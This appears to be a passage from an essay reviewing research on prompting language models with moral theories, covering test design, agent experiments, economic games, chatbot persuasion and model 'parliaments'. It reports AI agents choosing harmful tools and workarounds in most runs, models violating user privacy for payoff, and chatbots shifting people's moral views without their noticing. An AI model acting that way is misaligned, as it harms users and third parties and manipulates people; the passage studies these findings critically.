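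The test's value would depend largely on its cases. Each should state enough facts for the answer to follow from the theory, so that no other model has to judge it. The theory's answer should be listed first in half the cases, and it should be the more drastic option in half. Each case should come in several versions that change a relevant fact, an irrelevant fact or only the wording. The test should also cover subjects that the training didn't. For example, a model trained on cases about promises could be tested on organ donation or public spending.

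Testing whether fuller instructions or training do better would take more than 50 cases for each method. If one method followed the theory in 70% of cases and the other in 80%, the standard error of the difference would be about 9 percentage points with 50 cases each, so the 10-point gap could easily be chance. With 400 cases each, it would be about 3 points, small enough to tell the two methods apart.

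## What happens when prompted theories are put to use

Researchers haven't settled which prompts or training make a model follow a theory best, but they already use short theory prompts to steer agents (models that act through software tools), influence people in conversation and set up panels of models that vote. How closely a model needs to follow the theory depends on the use. A crude prompt may be good enough for a developer who wants an agent to do less harm, as long as it reduces the number of harmful acts, which the developer can count, but someone who wants to know what utilitarianism recommends needs a model that follows it.

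### Agents with a theory in the system prompt

Wang and colleagues put agents in 16 simulated work situations in finance, healthcare, programming and computer security. Each agent had three compliant tools and three harmful ones, and a run counted as misaligned if it ended with the agent choosing a harmful tool. They tested their three ethical modules on one model, Qwen3-235B, in two experiments. In the first, the harmful tools produced strong warnings but still worked, and in the second, the system refused to run them. The table shows the percentage of misaligned runs.

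| Ethical module | Tools gave warnings | System refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3 | 79.7 |
| Utilitarian | 98.7 | 56.8 |
| Deontological | 65.6 | 71.9 |
| Virtue | 92.9 | 69.9 |

The utilitarian module had the best result when the system refused harmful actions and the worst when it didn't. Wang and colleagues suggest that weighing costs and benefits favours compliance in the first case and can justify breaking rules in the second. A real utilitarian might well behave like this, since a blocked action achieves nothing. But when the system refused, the module raised the share of runs in which the agent used no harmful tool only from 19.6% to 21.3%. Most of the improvement came from agents that tried something harmful but didn't finish. The virtue module also reduced misaligned endings, but it lowered the share of runs with no harmful tool use to 7.7%.

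The figures also vary a lot when the ethical module stays the same. With tools that only gave warnings and no ethical module, Qwen3-235B's misalignment rate was 70.3% in the table, 86.4% in the paper's main comparison of models and 90.8% in a variation on the other experiment, although the settings appear identical. Given this variation, the deontological module's reductions of 5 and 8 points are too small to credit to deontology.

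The larger effects may come from the phrases about flexible and strict enforcement. The agent's standard goal was already to put one party's interests above other constraints and to use workarounds if necessary. A utilitarian would object to that goal because it ignores everyone else's welfare. But the utilitarian module's phrase about flexible rules fits the goal well, so the agent may have received the same permission twice. The virtue module's emphasis on loyalty and obedience also supported the goal.

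A researcher could separate the effects of the theory and the phrase by testing each of three theory instructions (none, utilitarian, deontological) with each of three enforcement phrases (none, flexible, strict). If the flexible phrase increased harmful endings just as much without utilitarianism, the phrase would be responsible for the increase.

Other changes to the prompt had more consistent effects. Describing the agent's goal in softer terms reduced the share of misaligned runs by 26 percentage points in one experiment and 18 in the other, and telling the agent that it was responsible for its actions reduced it by 13 and 17. A developer who only wants a safer agent could start with those changes and leave out moral theory. But the 98.7% figure does not show that utilitarianism makes agents dangerous.

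### Doing the right thing at a cost

Agents may also ignore moral considerations that everyone in the debate would accept. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had nine models play two repeated games that reward selfishness, the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. In the public goods game, players decide how much to pay into a shared fund, which grows and is then divided equally. The prompts named no moral theory. The researchers compared a neutral version of each game with three moral settings: a contract to report earnings truthfully, the protection of users' privacy, and the choice of a production process that doesn't harm the environment.

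In the privacy version of the prisoner's dilemma, the model runs a technology company with one rival. The two companies compete for 100 new users a month and get 50 each if both respect privacy. If only one violates it, that company gets 75 and the other gets 25. If both violate it, the scandal leaves them with 30 each. Violating privacy therefore wins a company more users in any single month, whatever its rival does.

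The moral settings increased cooperation in every model, but often not by much. GPT-4o's average rose from 20.1% to 68.1%, while DeepSeek-R1's rose from 0.7% to 15.3%. Averages across the nine models ranged from 7.9% to 76.3%, and six were still below 50%. Every model cooperated less when low earnings could end the game for it. In a small check on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, rewording the prompts changed the cooperation score by only 1.8 points on average, so the selfish choices don't seem to result from how the prompts were worded.

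All three moral theories would probably favour respecting users' privacy here. If the rival company violates privacy, a utilitarian has two reasons to respect it. Doing so keeps the two companies' combined number of users at 100 instead of 60, and it spares the company's own users the harm. A Kantian would object that users can't agree to a violation they don't know about, and a virtue ethicist would say that an honest person wouldn't deceive them.

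A theory prompt that improved a model's moral verdicts might therefore barely improve its conduct. Backmann and colleagues didn't separately ask the models what was right, so we can't tell whether they recognised the moral option and rejected it. The models may also have assumed that a chief executive should pursue profit. A researcher could test how a theory affects both judgement and conduct by adding it to the prompt and asking for a verdict and a choice in the same situation. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may act differently.

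### Influence on people

For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two GPT-4o chatbots, one with deontological principles and one with utilitarian principles. They had people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of the chatbots and judge each dilemma afterwards.

In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act produces a greater good, so the theories conflict. In the other ten, the benefit is too small to justify the harm on either theory. The researchers used a standard method called process dissociation to give each person a separate score for each theory. If a person rejects a share *r* of the harmful acts when the theories conflict and a share *s* when they agree, then

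utilitarian score = *s* − *r*, and deontological score = *r* ÷ (1 − utilitarian score).

For example, someone who rejects four of ten acts when the theories conflict and nine of ten when they agree has a utilitarian score of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and a deontological score of 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. The deontological score measures a tendency to reject harm whatever its benefits, so someone who finds harm upsetting can score as high as someone who has studied Kant.

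The first study followed 124 people. Immediately after the conversations, those who talked with the deontological chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on deontology than the other group, and those who talked with the utilitarian chatbot scored 0.98 higher on utilitarianism. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues take this as evidence that people had internalised the principles. But the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas, so some people may have remembered their conclusions about particular cases. New dilemmas would have tested whether their general outlook had changed.

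A second study, with 274 people in the United States, included a group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with that group, people who used the deontological chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on deontology, and people who used the utilitarian one scored 0.67 higher on utilitarianism. Everyone then imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies, including compulsory vaccination, gun restrictions and legal assisted dying, and rated how much they agreed with each policy and how likely they were to vote for it.

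The researchers estimated how much the chatbots changed these ratings through their effect on people's moral scores. The deontological chatbot raised deontological scores, which lowered agreement with ten of the policies and willingness to vote for all 11 by about 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant effect of this kind. These estimates cover only the influence through moral scores, not differences in overall support. Nobody cast a real vote, so the study doesn't show that the shift affected real decisions.

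Deontology doesn't imply opposition to new policies in general, so the pattern also raises a question about what people learned. A deontologist has a strong reason to reject the proposal to torture terrorists, but might support a policy that protects people's freedom to make their own medical choices. Lyu and colleagues had predicted the pattern because they expected deontological thinking to make people wary of taking part in harm, and so more inclined to keep things as they are. If they are right, people may have learned a general caution about acting rather than how to apply the theory.

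A chatbot can influence people's moral judgments without being given a moral theory. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were, from 1 to 9. Their chatbot then tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average of the ratings it had tried to lower fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation and 6.81 at the follow-up. For the 26 people with ratings it had tried to raise, the average of those ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67. Ratings of acts they had discussed with a neutral chatbot hardly changed. The conversations had little lasting effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts.

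Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer again. The chatbot pushed people in the same direction, so the shift might have happened without it. The neutral conversations are an imperfect check on this, because ratings in that condition started near the middle. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this explanation. Participants rated the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, which the researchers take as a sign that participants hadn't noticed the attempt to influence them.

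Persuasiveness is therefore poor evidence of fidelity. Lyu and colleagues checked that their chatbots' answers matched the intended principles, but they didn't compare accurate and inaccurate versions of a theory, so a crude version might have persuaded people just as well. That would matter a great deal for a system that teaches ethics, because students could be persuaded by a chatbot's Kantian arguments and come away with a mistaken idea of what Kant thought.

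### A parliament of theories

How faithfully a model follows its theory matters most when a system uses several prompted models to represent different theories. The idea comes from work on moral uncertainty, the problem of what to do when you don't know which moral theory is true. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) propose that a person imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it. The delegates negotiate compromises and vote.

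In the version Newberry and Ord favour, delegates negotiate as if a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This gives even a small minority something to bargain with. But the option with the most votes wins, so a very unpopular option can't win by luck. They argue that this protects minority theories without letting any theory dominate because it assigns enormous stakes. It also doesn't require measuring a broken promise and a loss of welfare on a common scale.

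Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler propose automating the parliament with a utilitarian, a deontological and a virtue ethics delegate. Each delegate writes an answer, and the others revise it in turn. All the delegates then score the revised answers from 0 to 1, and the answer with the highest total, weighted by confidence in each theory, wins. The researchers argue that such a system would take more into account than any single theory, be harder to manipulate, and be much faster and cheaper than a human panel.

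All of this assumes that each delegate represents its theory. In the case of the charity that promised a donor a library, building the library was worth 100 units of welfare, and secretly funding the clinic, with a 5% risk of discovery, was worth 140. The clinic's patients would otherwise get the same treatment after a longer wait. The parliament has one delegate for each theory, but all of them run on the same model, and the model's default answer is that money should go where it helps most.

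| Delegate | Faithful vote | Actual vote | Stated reason for actual vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Clinic | Clinic | It produces more welfare |
| Deontologist | Library | Clinic | There is a duty to help the sick |
| Virtue ethicist | Library | Clinic | A compassionate person would help |

Faithful delegates would choose the library by two votes to one. But here the deontologist and the virtue ethicist share the default view, so the clinic wins unanimously. The parliament has counted one opinion three times, but to a reader the result looks like agreement among three independent moral traditions.

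The false parliament has also missed the compromise of asking the donor's permission, because no delegate speaks for the donor and so none has a reason to suggest it. If the donor is 50% likely to agree, asking is worth 130 to the utilitarian (the average of 160 and 100), less than the 140 for secretly funding the clinic. But a faithful utilitarian delegate would accept asking, because it would otherwise expect a lottery with a two-thirds chance of the library and a one-third chance of the clinic, worth only about 113. The other faithful delegates would also prefer asking to a one-third chance of deceiving the donor.

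Ouwerx and colleagues worry that a deontological delegate might recommend sacrificing one person to save five in order to earn high scores from the other delegates. Their design therefore rewards a delegate for winning only if its revised answer also scores well enough by its own theory. But another model prompted with the same theory gives that score, and it could share the delegate's mistakes.

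The researchers tested only the scoring, not the revisions, a debate or a vote. Claude, Bard and ChatGPT saw 40 answers to moral questions with human scores for each theory, and then scored 20 new answers. They report 57.3% less error than when the models gave one score for all three theories without any examples. That comparison is unfair because one number can't match three different targets. If the human scores are 1, 0.1 and 0.8, even the best single score leaves a large error. Over all 20 answers, the lowest possible total squared error for single scores is about 2.8, while the models that gave three scores had totals of 2.98 to 3.78. The experiment shows very little about whether the delegates could represent their theories.

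Debate can also change the result in ways that no theory requires. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had copies of the same model discuss moral dilemmas in pairs or threes, without assigning them theories. In dilemmas about directly harming one person to help others, all six models rated the harm as more acceptable after discussion than when they answered alone. Discussion multiplied the odds of a higher acceptability rating by about 1.8. A parliament could therefore become more willing to sacrifice someone because its delegates had talked, even if none of them had offered a good argument for it.

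Using different models would add some genuine disagreement. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), pairs of models from among GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged 1,000 everyday dilemmas and agreed on only 53% to 66% of them before any debate. But differences between companies' models aren't differences between moral theories, so a parliament of several models could still have no member that follows Kantian ethics faithfully.

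A panel that represents moral theories only roughly can still help find considerations that people have overlooked. In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) had two panels of AI personas debate who should get scarce ventilators. The personas represented moral theories and interested groups, such as disability rights advocates. Both panels favoured a weighted lottery that didn't take ventilators away from patients already using them. Changing some of the members drew attention to legal risk, public trust and the moral distress of staff, and four of the personas that sat on both panels ended up with different positions. A hospital committee could investigate those concerns even if the "deontologist" that raised one didn't follow Kant's theory faithfully. It shouldn't treat the panels' agreement as evidence that the main moral theories support the policy.

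Before counting such votes, a developer could have each delegate vote alone on cases where the theories disagree, then compare its votes with those of a copy of the model that has no theory in its prompt. If the deontologist nearly always votes the same way as that copy, even when deontology requires something else, including it only gives the model's default view another vote.
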